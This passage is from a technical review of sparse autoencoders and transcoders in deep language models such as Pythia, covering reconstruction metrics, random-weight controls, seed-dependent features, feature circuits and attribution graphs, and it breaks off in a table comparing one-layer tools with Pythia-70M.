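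Rajamanoharan and colleagues used gelu-1l to test which parts of the gated autoencoder's design mattered. Correcting only the feature strengths of an ordinary autoencoder removed shrinkage but did not produce most of the improvement. They concluded that gated autoencoders also learn better directions. Gated autoencoders also outperformed ordinary ones at every Pythia site they tested. At the MLP output of layer 16, for example, an ordinary autoencoder needed 80 active features per token to recover 78% of the loss, while a gated one needed 38 and had a smaller dictionary. This is good evidence that an improvement studied in detail on a one-layer model can carry over to a 32-layer model.

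Conmy had earlier found that shuffling the activations before training made little difference on gelu-1l, but it was important on Pythia-2.8B. The Pythia texts were also longer, at 2,048 tokens instead of 128. Activations from the same text resemble each other, so without shuffling, a training batch from long texts has less variety. Text length alone, rather than the model's depth, may therefore explain the difference.

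The table shows gated autoencoders with similar numbers of active features. "Added loss" is the increase over the intact model's loss. The intact loss is 1.97 for Pythia-2.8B and 2.54 for Gemma-7B.

| Model and site | Layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Added loss, reconstruction | Added loss, site set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gelu-1l, MLP neurons | only layer | 0–100 (plotted range) | 88–100% (plotted range) | not reported | not reported |
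| Pythia-2.8B, MLP output | 4 | 29 | 89.3% | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| | 12 | 35 | 81.3% | 0.009 | 0.047 |
| | 16 | 38 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 0.040 |
| | 20 | 31 | 93.3% | 0.009 | 0.132 |
| | 28 | 48 | 80.0% | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention output | 16 | 39 | 87.2% | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| Pythia-2.8B, residual stream | 16 | 38 | 97.5% | 0.246 | 9.712 |
| Gemma-7B, MLP output | 6 | 45 | 89.1% | 0.025 | 0.234 |
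| | 13 | 36 | 76.4% | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| | 20 | 36 | 89.6% | 0.015 | 0.146 |
| | 27 | 27 | 96.5% | 0.832 | 23.569 |

The autoencoder for Pythia's MLP recovers a much higher percentage of the loss at layer 20 than at layer 16, but the reconstructions add almost exactly the same loss in all five layers. The percentages differ because removing the MLP raises the loss by 0.132 at layer 20 and only 0.040 at layer 16.

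The residual stream has the highest percentage of any Pythia row, even though reconstructing it adds 28 times as much loss as reconstructing the MLP in the same layer. Setting the stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far and raises the loss to 11.7, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

Loss recovered can exceed 100%. At the attention output of Gemma-7B's last layer, one ordinary autoencoder recovered 121% with almost no active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the text they used differed from Gemma's training data, and that replacing the attention output with a constant lowered the loss on this text. The conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, calls zero "arguably too poor a baseline" and prefers the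 average activation. It also suggests reporting the added loss directly, which allows comparisons between sites in the same model.

The range plotted for gelu-1l lies above most of the MLP percentages for Pythia, but the two measure different things. The autoencoders reconstructed neurons in gelu-1l and the MLP's output in Pythia. More importantly, setting the MLP to zero removes every neuron in gelu-1l but only one thirty-second of them in Pythia-2.8B. A fairer comparison would replace all 32 of Pythia-2.8B's MLPs at once. If each replacement added 0.009 and the errors added up, the total would be about 0.29. The errors might instead compound or partly cancel, and we can't tell which from the published figures because they come from replacing one site at a time.

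The paper's human ratings bear more directly on depth. Five raters, all authors or colleagues, judged 150 Pythia features from both kinds of autoencoder without knowing where each came from. Their ratings did not differ significantly between layers and showed no trend from early layers to late ones. This is mildly encouraging, although with 30 features per layer a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. The raters judged no features from gelu-1l, so the ratings provide no evidence about the step from one layer to several.

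Dead features were more common in the deepest layer than in the shallowest at two of the three sites. In the gated dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia's residual stream, over 98% of the features were alive at layer 4, compared with 30–41% at layer 28. For the attention output, the share of live features fell from 91–96% at layer 4 to 68–72% at layer 28, but not steadily. It was 64–74% at layer 12 and higher at layers 16 and 20. For the MLP output, the share stayed above 94% in every layer, so a test on that site alone would have missed the problem.

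Newer designs have largely replaced both kinds of autoencoder. The same team moved on to JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn the threshold directly. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. *SAEBench* (2025) is a common benchmark for comparing designs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses gating, adapting it to pairs of features that tend to move in opposite directions. The numbers in the table are therefore not the best available for Pythia, but they are still useful because one team measured all three models.

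### Autoencoders on random transformers

An autoencoder that detects what a model has learned should give worse results on a model that has learned nothing. To test this, Heap and colleagues randomised the weights of Pythia models of many sizes in several ways, then trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model explained the features and tested the explanations. In many settings, the explanation scores and reconstruction measures were similar for random and trained models.

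An earlier version of the paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The current title makes a narrower claim, that automated metrics don't distinguish trained transformers from randomly initialized ones. This claim fits the evidence better, because equal scores could mean either that the features of trained models are no more meaningful than those of random ones, or that the two sets of features differ in ways the scores don't measure.

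A likely reason that a random transformer has explainable features is that it still carries the identity of the current token. Every "Barack" starts from the same vector, and Pythia's first MLP, which reads only the current token, turns that vector into another fixed one. Even with random weights, the activations form one cluster for each token, and a feature that marks one cluster is very easy to explain.

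On explanations of activations, the measure both studies used, Anthropic's control with shuffled weights did not favour the trained model either, although it seems to contradict the other result. The trained model did better only when the test measured each feature's effect on the next token. That effect can be computed directly from the weights in a one-layer model, but for an early layer of Pythia, one would have to trace the feature through all the later layers.

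So the control shows that explanation scores are a weak test in both one-layer models and Pythia, and that one layer offers an easy second test. It does not show that autoencoders work in one layer and fail in Pythia. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* adds to the doubt about reconstruction as a test, since autoencoders with frozen parts did nearly as well as fully trained ones. Anyone using autoencoders on Pythia can at least repeat the measurement on a randomised copy of the model and compare the two results, which is more informative than either score alone.

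### Features that follow single tokens

If clusters of tokens explain the result for random models, they should also affect dictionaries for trained ones. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, looked for this effect in a public set of autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. These estimates are for GPT-2 small and may not hold for Pythia.

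They attribute this to the training data. At the first position after the start marker, activations depend on only one token, so a common token produces exactly the same activations there every time. Short, frequent phrases produce nearly the same activations each time they occur. Any particular long-range relationship is far rarer. An autoencoder that minimises average error can therefore reduce it most by memorising common tokens. Consistent with this, isolated tokens had lower reconstruction error the more often they appeared in the training text.

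Dooms and Wilhelm looked for such features by giving the model each vocabulary token on its own, after a start marker, and recording which features activated. In layer 8, about three quarters of the features activated on at least one token. A minority activated on none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

Single-token features persist in deep layers because the residual stream keeps much of its initial information. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the stream at the end of a prompt with the stream for each vocabulary token on its own. In more than 20% of prompts, the nearest match was the prompt's last token or a close variant, such as the same word with a capital letter. This held in every layer and model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

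Their remedy is to give the autoencoder a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f + b_d + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. Training starts from the activations that the token produces without context. For "Barack", the table supplies what all occurrences of "Barack" have in common, and the features only have to represent what the rest of the sentence changes. The encoder stays the same, so computing feature activations does not require the table.

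In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, this gave equally good reconstructions with about 25% fewer active features. Less than 5% of the features now responded to any single token. In a blind comparison that scored complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK autoencoders and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ordinary ones. These averages cover only 20 features from each dictionary, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary.

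They also tried the table on Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. The added loss below is a percentage of the model's own loss.

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | TopK autoencoder | With token table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The table helps in all three layers, but less in the later ones, as one would expect if context gradually displaces the token's identity in the residual stream. However, three layers of one model are weak evidence for a trend, and these autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few to train them fully. The ordinary version showed no sign of catching up during that training.

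Single-token features may not be a fault, since a model needs information about its current token and a bigram prediction requires little else. Dooms and Wilhelm, however, suspect that these features reflect how often tokens appear in the text more than anything interesting inside the model. One test is to remove such a feature and see whether the prediction gets worse. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the result depends on the family of autoencoder. In the same model, removing the feature can destroy the prediction of its token under one family, while under another a substitute takes over almost immediately.

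That 2026 paper places 91% of GPT-2 small's single-token features in the first layer, but it defines them differently from the work that found a large share in layer 8. It counts only features that are active on one vocabulary item and its variants. A feature in layer 8 may respond to an isolated "Barack" and also to many other things, in which case it reconstructs a common token without meeting that definition.

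*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) attributes the bias towards surface features to the training objective. An ordinary autoencoder has to reproduce the model's state at each token separately. Temporal autoencoders, a newer variant, also encourage neighbouring tokens to have similar features, but they still have to reproduce every individual state. The paper proposes learning features from longer chunks of text instead.

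Depth probably doesn't cause these features, since Anthropic's one-layer dictionaries contained them too. Surprisingly many of them remain in the middle of a deep model, where one might have hoped to find features that depend on several layers of computation. A dictionary can look good there even if it mostly describes information that a bigram table already uses.

### Features that change with the random seed

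A list of the features that a model really uses should not depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only this seed. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. They found the same kind of disagreement in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. They conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

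Features were more reproducible in autoencoders with ReLU and the older sparsity penalty, the combination used in Anthropic's one-layer study, than in TopK autoencoders, even at equal sparsity. TopK performed better on the usual measures, so improving on those measures did not make features more reproducible.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well using different directions, so learning different features does not necessarily mean performing worse. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared training runs with two seeds at three layers and found the results robust. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also holds that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

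Suppose, for example, that part of the activations varies within a plane. One training run describes the plane with directions at 0° and 90°, and another uses 45° and 135°. Each direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its best match in the other dictionary, so a strict comparison would count no shared features even though both runs found the same plane.

According to Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, much of the disagreement is of this kind. They estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and designs. Stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. The individual directions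 changed, but they tended to fall within the same smaller subspaces of activation space.

This answers part of the objection. If the important features recur, a researcher can estimate each feature's stability and be cautious with the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several seeds and obtained more stable dictionaries that explained as much of the variance. The idea of a single correct list is harder to defend, because the activations don't determine which directions within a shared subspace are the real ones.

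No comparison yet shows that random seeds matter more in deep models than in one-layer ones. Anthropic correlated the features of two separately trained one-layer transformers, while Paulo and Belrose changed only the autoencoder's seed and counted how many features recurred. The two studies' dictionaries also differed in size and design.

### Evidence that would isolate depth

Several of the problems so far arise even when the model stays the same. Changing the autoencoder's seed changes the features, and changing the family of autoencoder changes whether a single-token feature is necessary. Depth can't explain these differences, because the dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model. Any study of depth therefore has to measure this variation first, by training several autoencoders at each site. If dictionaries for one model differ from each other as much as a shallow model's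 dictionaries differ from a deep model's, the comparison isn't evidence that depth has an effect.

Comparing Pythia models can also help separate the effect of depth from that of size. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have 16 and 24 layers, but the same width, neurons per layer, training data and layout. The match isn't perfect, since Pythia-1B has half as many attention heads in each layer. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers, but the larger model is twice as wide. If dictionaries get worse from Pythia-1B to Pythia-1.4B, but not from Pythia-410M to Pythia-1.4B, depth is a better explanation than size.

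Neither pair includes a one-layer model. To include one, someone would have to train a series of models with, for example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers on the Pile, using Pythia's layout and one fixed width. A second series trained on gelu-1l's mixture of web text and code would show how much the results depend on the data. Examining both the first and last layers of every model would also help, because a decline that appears only in late layers of deep models has a different cause from one that already affects the first layer, which receives the same inputs however many layers follow it.

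The autoencoders also need to match in site, dictionary size, number of active features and amount of training. If a failure disappears with a larger dictionary or longer training, the autoencoder was too small or undertrained. Deeper models may need larger dictionaries and more training, so studying them would take more compute, but that wouldn't make the method wrong for them.

Each model in the series would also need a randomised copy and an autoencoder with a token table. Suppose the trained model's advantage over its randomised copy shrinks as layers are added, and that this holds across all seeds and designs, even with large dictionaries and after the table accounts for single tokens. That would be strong evidence that the method captures learned computation less well in deeper models. If the advantage stays the same while explanation scores fall, the features may only have become harder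 to describe.

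## Explaining features that act through later layers

In a one-layer model, an MLP feature affects the logits only directly, through the unembedding. This allowed Bricken and colleagues to explain both when a feature is active and what it does. In a deeper model, later heads and neurons also read the feature, and its effect through them can outweigh its direct effect. An explanation of a feature in the middle of Pythia therefore has to cover the later layers, which are themselves hard to understand.

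### Counting the paths

Pythia-70M has six layers, so there are five more layers between a feature written by the first MLP and the logits. In each one, the feature's effect can stay in the residual stream, pass through the attention heads or pass through the MLP. It can't pass through both the heads and the MLP in the same layer because Pythia runs them in parallel, as Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. That gives $3^5 = 243$ paths to the logits.

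| MLP that writes the feature | Paths to the logits |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 243 |
| Layer 2 | 81 |
| Layer 3 | 27 |
| Layer 4 | 9 |
| Layer 5 | 3 |
| Layer 6 | 1 |

In the standard layout, a path can also go through attention and then the MLP of the same layer. This fourth option would raise the number of paths from 243 to 1,024. Counting Pythia-70M's eight heads separately gives ten options per layer and 100,000 paths. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, a first-layer feature has $3^{31}$ paths, about 600 trillion, even when each layer's heads are counted together.

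For small changes, each path is one term in an exact formula. Let $d_i$ be the direction that feature $i$ adds to the residual stream, and let $A_l$ and $M_l$ be the derivatives of layer $l$'s attention and MLP outputs with respect to the stream. Apart from the final layer normalisation, the effect of a first-layer feature is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logits}}{\partial f_i} = W_U\,(I + A_6 + M_6)(I + A_5 + M_5)\cdots(I + A_2 + M_2)\,d_i$$

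where the matrices act on all token positions at once, since attention can carry the feature to later tokens. Multiplying out the brackets gives 243 products. One of them is $W_U d_i$, the counterpart of the logit weights in a one-layer model. The other 242 each contain at least one derivative that changes with the text, so the feature has no fixed list of tokens that it promotes.

Freezing the attention patterns makes only the 32 paths that use just attention and the residual stream linear. The remaining 211 pass through at least one MLP. Many of them probably have almost no effect, so the practical problem is to find the few that matter.

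### Whether acting on the logits makes features readable

In a forum discussion of the one-layer study, one reader argued that the study's features are best understood as directions of change in the logits. For example, the features for "the" in one kind of text respond to odd categories of input, but each is active wherever the MLP can improve the prediction by raising the logits of a particular group of tokens. On this view, one-layer features are easy to interpret partly because they act on the logits of tokens that people can read. A feature in an inner layer acts on other neurons and heads, which can use directions that don't correspond to any list of tokens.

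Another reader argued that acting directly on the logits can also make features harder to understand. If a single feature has activation $a$ and dominates the prediction, the odds between two tokens are

$$\frac{P(2)}{P(1)} = e^{a(\ell_2 - \ell_1)}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are its logit weights. As $a$ grows, the odds can only rise or only fall. Suppose a text implies a temperature, and the next word is "pleasant" or "extreme". "Pleasant" is most likely at moderate temperatures, so its odds should rise and then fall, and no single feature can do that. Two can. One adds 0.2 to the log-odds for every degree, and the other subtracts 0.4 for every degree above 20. Starting from −2 at 0 degrees, the log-odds reach 2 at 20 degrees and return to −2 at 40. Neither feature is simply "temperature", though a deeper model could store the temperature as one feature and leave the rest to a later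 MLP. A shallow model may therefore need more features for the same idea, which would offset some of the advantage of its smaller size.

If features were readable only because they act directly on the logits, features that act through later layers should be little more readable than neurons. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M and had human raters score the readability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Some were chosen at random, and others from those with the largest effects on two tasks.

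| Selection | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effects on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effects on classifying biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

This counts against the strong version of the argument. However, the scores are not separated by layer, and the raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They saw the texts that activate each feature and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the feature was removed. Those changes include the feature's effects through all its paths, so a rater could understand its overall effect without knowing how later layers produced it.

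Some inner features work through later ones. Marks and colleagues found a feature that recognises the repeated pattern in sequences like "A3 … A" and copies information from the "3". A later feature that moves to the next item in a series then helps predict "4". A researcher who looked only at the copying feature's direct path to the output would miss its part in that prediction.

### Estimating effects with gradients

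To find which features matter, Marks and colleagues compare two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's preference between two verb forms:

$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when the model runs on "The teacher" with only that feature set to its value for "The teachers". Measuring it exactly requires a separate run for every feature. Pythia-70M has 19 dictionaries of 32,768 features each (one for the embedding and three for each layer), or about 623,000 features.

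Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

It needs three steps:

1. Run the model on both inputs and store every feature's activation.
2. Work backwards from $m$ on the first input to get the gradient for every feature at once.
3. Multiply each gradient by the difference between the feature's two activations.

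In a one-layer model, this estimate is exact for MLP features, apart from layer normalisation. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and an MLP feature affects the logits linearly. In a deeper model, later neurons can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a patched feature raises the input of a later GELU neuron from −3 to 3. The neuron's output rises by about 3, but the estimate multiplies the input change of 6 by GELU's slope at −3, which is about −0.012, and gives −0.07.

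Marks and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient at ten points between the two activations, a form of integrated gradients. For the GELU neuron, their ten points give an estimate of 3.3. In Pythia-70M, the simple gradient was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects for the first MLP and the early residual stream, which have the most layers between them and the output. Averaging improved those estimates considerably, but the computation it requires grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model.

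### Sparse feature circuits in Pythia-70M

A sparse feature circuit is a graph of the features that matter for one behaviour and the connections between them. Marks and colleagues build it by writing each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \epsilon$$

where $v_i$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because $\epsilon$ is included, the sum equals the original activation exactly, and the model's output doesn't change. Features and error terms become nodes in the graph. The method keeps those whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then estimates the effect of each connection and filters these in the same way. When one residual stream feature affects another in the next layer, it subtracts the influence that already passes through the attention or MLP between them, to avoid counting that influence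 twice.

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that work against the right answer. For example, if the empty circuit scores 0, the full model 2 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 1.5.

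Circuits built from features needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. *RelP* (2025) confirms both figures using a different method to estimate effects, but with the same autoencoders. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers are about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

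These faithfulness scores leave out the first two layers, where components mostly respond to particular words. The held-out sentences contain different words, so Marks and colleagues saw no reason to expect the early parts of a circuit to carry over.

The circuits that people have interpreted explain less. After a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", even though "managers" is closer. The circuit for this case has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Its early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and other features detect where the relative clause begins. At the end of the clause, attention moves information about the subject to the last position, where later features favour the matching verb form. The circuit for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares over 85% of these features.

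A different grammatical task needed much larger circuits. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a reading that later words may rule out. In Pythia-70M, a circuit needed many hundreds of features to reach a faithfulness near 1, too many to label by hand. Smaller circuits scored far below or far above 1. Changing the features that the researchers could interpret still reversed the model's preferences, while random changes had no effect. Researchers can evidently find features that control a behaviour long before they can explain most of that behaviour.

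Marks and colleagues also tested whether interpretations of inner features are accurate enough to guide changes to a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. Its circuit had 67 features, and a person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

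Removing the human-chosen features worked as well as removing the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender predictions, which can only be identified with labels the training set didn't provide. Removing 55 neurons chosen with such labels raised accuracy only to 75.5%. The success of the human choices is better evidence than a readability score, because the reader's judgements had to predict what would happen several layers later. Gender is a relatively easy case, though, since many of the features detect pronouns or gendered names.

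### The reconstruction errors

Some nodes in these circuits are error terms, which have no explanation. They hold the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, which is 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M. Each error term is a vector of 512 numbers, while a feature is a single number, so counting each as one node makes feature circuits look smaller than they are. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors of the MLP and attention autoencoders did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

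This matches the dictionaries' separate scores. Reconstructing the residual stream at a single layer adds 0.24–0.58 to the loss, compared with 0.06–0.15 for an MLP and 0.01–0.05 for attention. Every later layer loses whatever a residual stream dictionary misses, while a poorly reconstructed MLP output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

The errors may contain structured information that matters to later layers. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a similar agreement circuit in Gemma-2 2B, where removing the residual error nodes completely destroyed performance. Restoring a small group of features in the later middle layers repaired all the damage, so the errors must influence the prediction through those features. The post proposes that the errors contain parts of features that the model builds up over several layers, which no single-layer dictionary captures. An attempt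 to test this with crosscoders stalled during training. The repair shows which later features receive the missing information, but not what that information represents when it leaves the earlier layer. Some of the error may also be irreducible, as the post warns.

### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. *Some additional SAE thoughts* sets out why this is hard to explain. The new computation in an MLP happens at the bend in each neuron's activation function. Features seem to be spread over many neurons, so each feature changes any one neuron only slightly, and over such a small range the neuron is almost linear. A single feature therefore seems unable to use the nonlinearity that the MLP's new computation depends on.

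Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose 40 features each raise a GELU neuron's input by 0.05, together moving it from −1 to 1. The neuron's output rises by 1. Adding just one feature at the start lowers the output slightly, and 40 times that change is about −0.15. Removing just one feature at the end also lowers the output, and 40 times that drop is about 2.2. Neither figure is close to 1, so the features' combined contribution can't be worked out by testing them one at a time.

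Transcoders avoid the problem by replacing the MLP's computation. A transcoder reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict its output through a wider layer in which few features are active:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e\, x + b_e), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_d\, z + b_d$$

A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same form but reproduces its own input. In a transcoder, the encoder row $e_k$ of feature $k$ describes what the feature reads from the residual stream, and the decoder column $w_k$ describes what it writes back. If feature $j$ belongs to an earlier layer than feature $k$, its direct contribution to the input of $k$ at the same position is

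$$z_j\,(e_k \cdot w_j)$$

if we ignore layer normalisation. Only $z_j$ depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same everywhere, just like the logit weights of a one-layer feature. With a dot product of 0.3, an activation of 4 contributes 1.2. If the later feature has a bias of −1 and nothing else acts on it, this is enough to activate it. When a head carries the information from another position, the contribution becomes

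$$A_{ts}\, z_j\,(e_k \cdot W_{OV}\, w_j)$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $s$.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this division into fixed and text-dependent parts to trace circuits through MLPs. In models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, interpretability and preserving the model's behaviour. They also revealed new details of how GPT-2 small predicts a number greater than one earlier in its input.

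Transcoders also make the paths easier to manage. With the attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, a first-layer feature in Pythia-70M has 32 linear paths to the logits that avoid other MLPs, and their effects can be added into a single number. The other 211 paths go through features in later transcoders, and these features become nodes in a graph. However, a transcoder learns only to reproduce the MLP's outputs and can compute them differently, so its features are a hypothesis about the original neurons.

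### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced cross-layer transcoders and used them to study an 18-layer language model. A feature in such a transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The approximate output of the MLP in layer $l$ is then

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_d^{\,k \to l}\, z_k$$

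plus a constant. If several layers strengthen the same property, one feature can do the work of several and make the graph shorter. An 18-layer model needs 171 decoder matrices of this kind, compared with 18 for separate transcoders.

How closely a replacement model matches the original depends on how researchers build it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two versions. The full replacement model substitutes reconstructions for all MLP outputs, so an error in one layer changes what later layers receive. The local version runs on one prompt and adds the reconstruction errors back, which restores the original MLP outputs. This guarantees that its prediction for that prompt matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the features are correct.

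According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of *Circuit Tracing*, the full replacement with the largest cross-layer transcoder chose the same top token as the model on 50% of prompts. Nguyen's fixed n-gram rule reached 44% on a different model and different text, so 50% agreement alone doesn't show that the replacement captured the deeper computation.

An attribution graph explains one prediction of the local version. *Paper of the Day*, another summary, describes the step that makes this possible: freezing both the attention patterns and the denominators of layer normalisation. Every direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes these effects as follows:

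1. Run the model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. Treat the active features, the reconstruction errors and the input tokens as possible causes.
3. Compute the direct effect of each cause on every later feature and on the output logits.
4. Set chosen features to new values in the model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because a graph can match the model's outputs and still get the route wrong. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, and the model detects all three in two stages:

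$$a = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(a + z - 1)$$

The first MLP writes $a$ and the second writes $b$. A transcoder that follows this route has one feature for each, and both are active when all three inputs are 1. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use two features in the first layer:

$$p = \text{ReLU}(x + y + z - 2), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}(x + y - z - 1)$$

Feature $p$ writes both $a$ and $b$, while $q$ writes only $a$. The outputs are correct for all eight input combinations, and at most one feature is active at a time. A sparsity penalty therefore favours this shortcut, even though the real model takes two steps. If a researcher blocks $a$ in the model, $b$ disappears, but the shortcut graph predicts that $b$ will remain. In real language models, separate and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, though the evidence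 is preliminary.

According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend attribution graphs. Agreement between groups helps rule out software mistakes, but the groups could also agree because their methods share a bias toward sparse shortcuts.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Because attribution graphs use the freezing trick, they share its limitation of treating attention patterns as fixed. In "fork moon seven grey moon", the graph of an induction head would trace the prediction "seven" back to the earlier "seven" but not to the "moon" before it. The graph would therefore still predict "seven" if "lamp" replaced that first "moon".

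This omission is more serious in a deep model. In a one-layer model, a head's attention scores depend only on tokens and positions, so a researcher can look them up in the QK circuit. In a later layer, the query and the key can each contain many features. If 30 features are active at each of two positions, the attention score between them is a sum over 900 pairs, which the softmax then normalizes against the scores for all other positions. Jermyn and colleagues' substitute for an attention layer and Zhang and colleagues' 2026 certificates for single heads each address part of this problem, but neither fully explains how features determine attention throughout a model.

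### Features across layers

Each component of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so one might expect a feature to stay active once it appears. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's activation vector as a separate example. Because all layers share one dictionary, one can see directly in which layers each feature is active. Their main experiments used Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 32 active features per vector.

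One study measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over layers, using the variance of the layer number. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on half its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. Over all tokens, its average layer is 6 and the variance is 9, but for any single token the variance is 0. If the feature were equally active at both layers on every token, the variance would be 9 both over all tokens and for each single token.

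The features in Pythia were closer to the first pattern. Over 10 million tokens, an individual feature's variance was between 54% and 88% of the total variance over all features, and this share generally rose with model size. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of that feature's variance over all tokens. So most features can be active at many layers, but they tend to be active at just one on a given token.

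This is surprising because the activation vectors of neighbouring layers are similar, and more so in larger models. But small changes can accumulate. If a direction turns by 30 degrees in each layer, neighbouring versions have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but after three layers the direction is at right angles to where it began. A dictionary with fixed directions would then need new features for the same property. The limit of 32 active features could also contribute, since a feature can drop out of the active set if others become slightly stronger.

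Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for feature directions that rotate from layer to layer by using a tuned lens, a learned linear map from each layer's activations to those of the last layer. Features were then active at somewhat more layers for a single token, but their spread across layers decreased when measured over all tokens, and the main pattern remained. They conclude that changes in representation between layers are a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with sparse autoencoders.

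The drift also makes circuits harder to read, because a graph may contain several nodes for what a person would call one property. One remedy is to predict each layer's activations from an earlier layer with a linear map, and train the later dictionary only on what the map fails to predict. Each dictionary then describes what is new at its layer, and a change to an earlier feature carries forward through the map. These dictionaries explain less of the raw variance, partly because they are no longer trained on the predictable part, which is also the easiest to reconstruct.

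### One-layer tools in Pythia

Some tools for one-layer models work unchanged in Pythia because they only require recording activations or running the model. Others work only if there are no layers between the feature and the logits.

| Tool | In a one-layer model | In Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Finding texts that activate a feature | works | unchanged |
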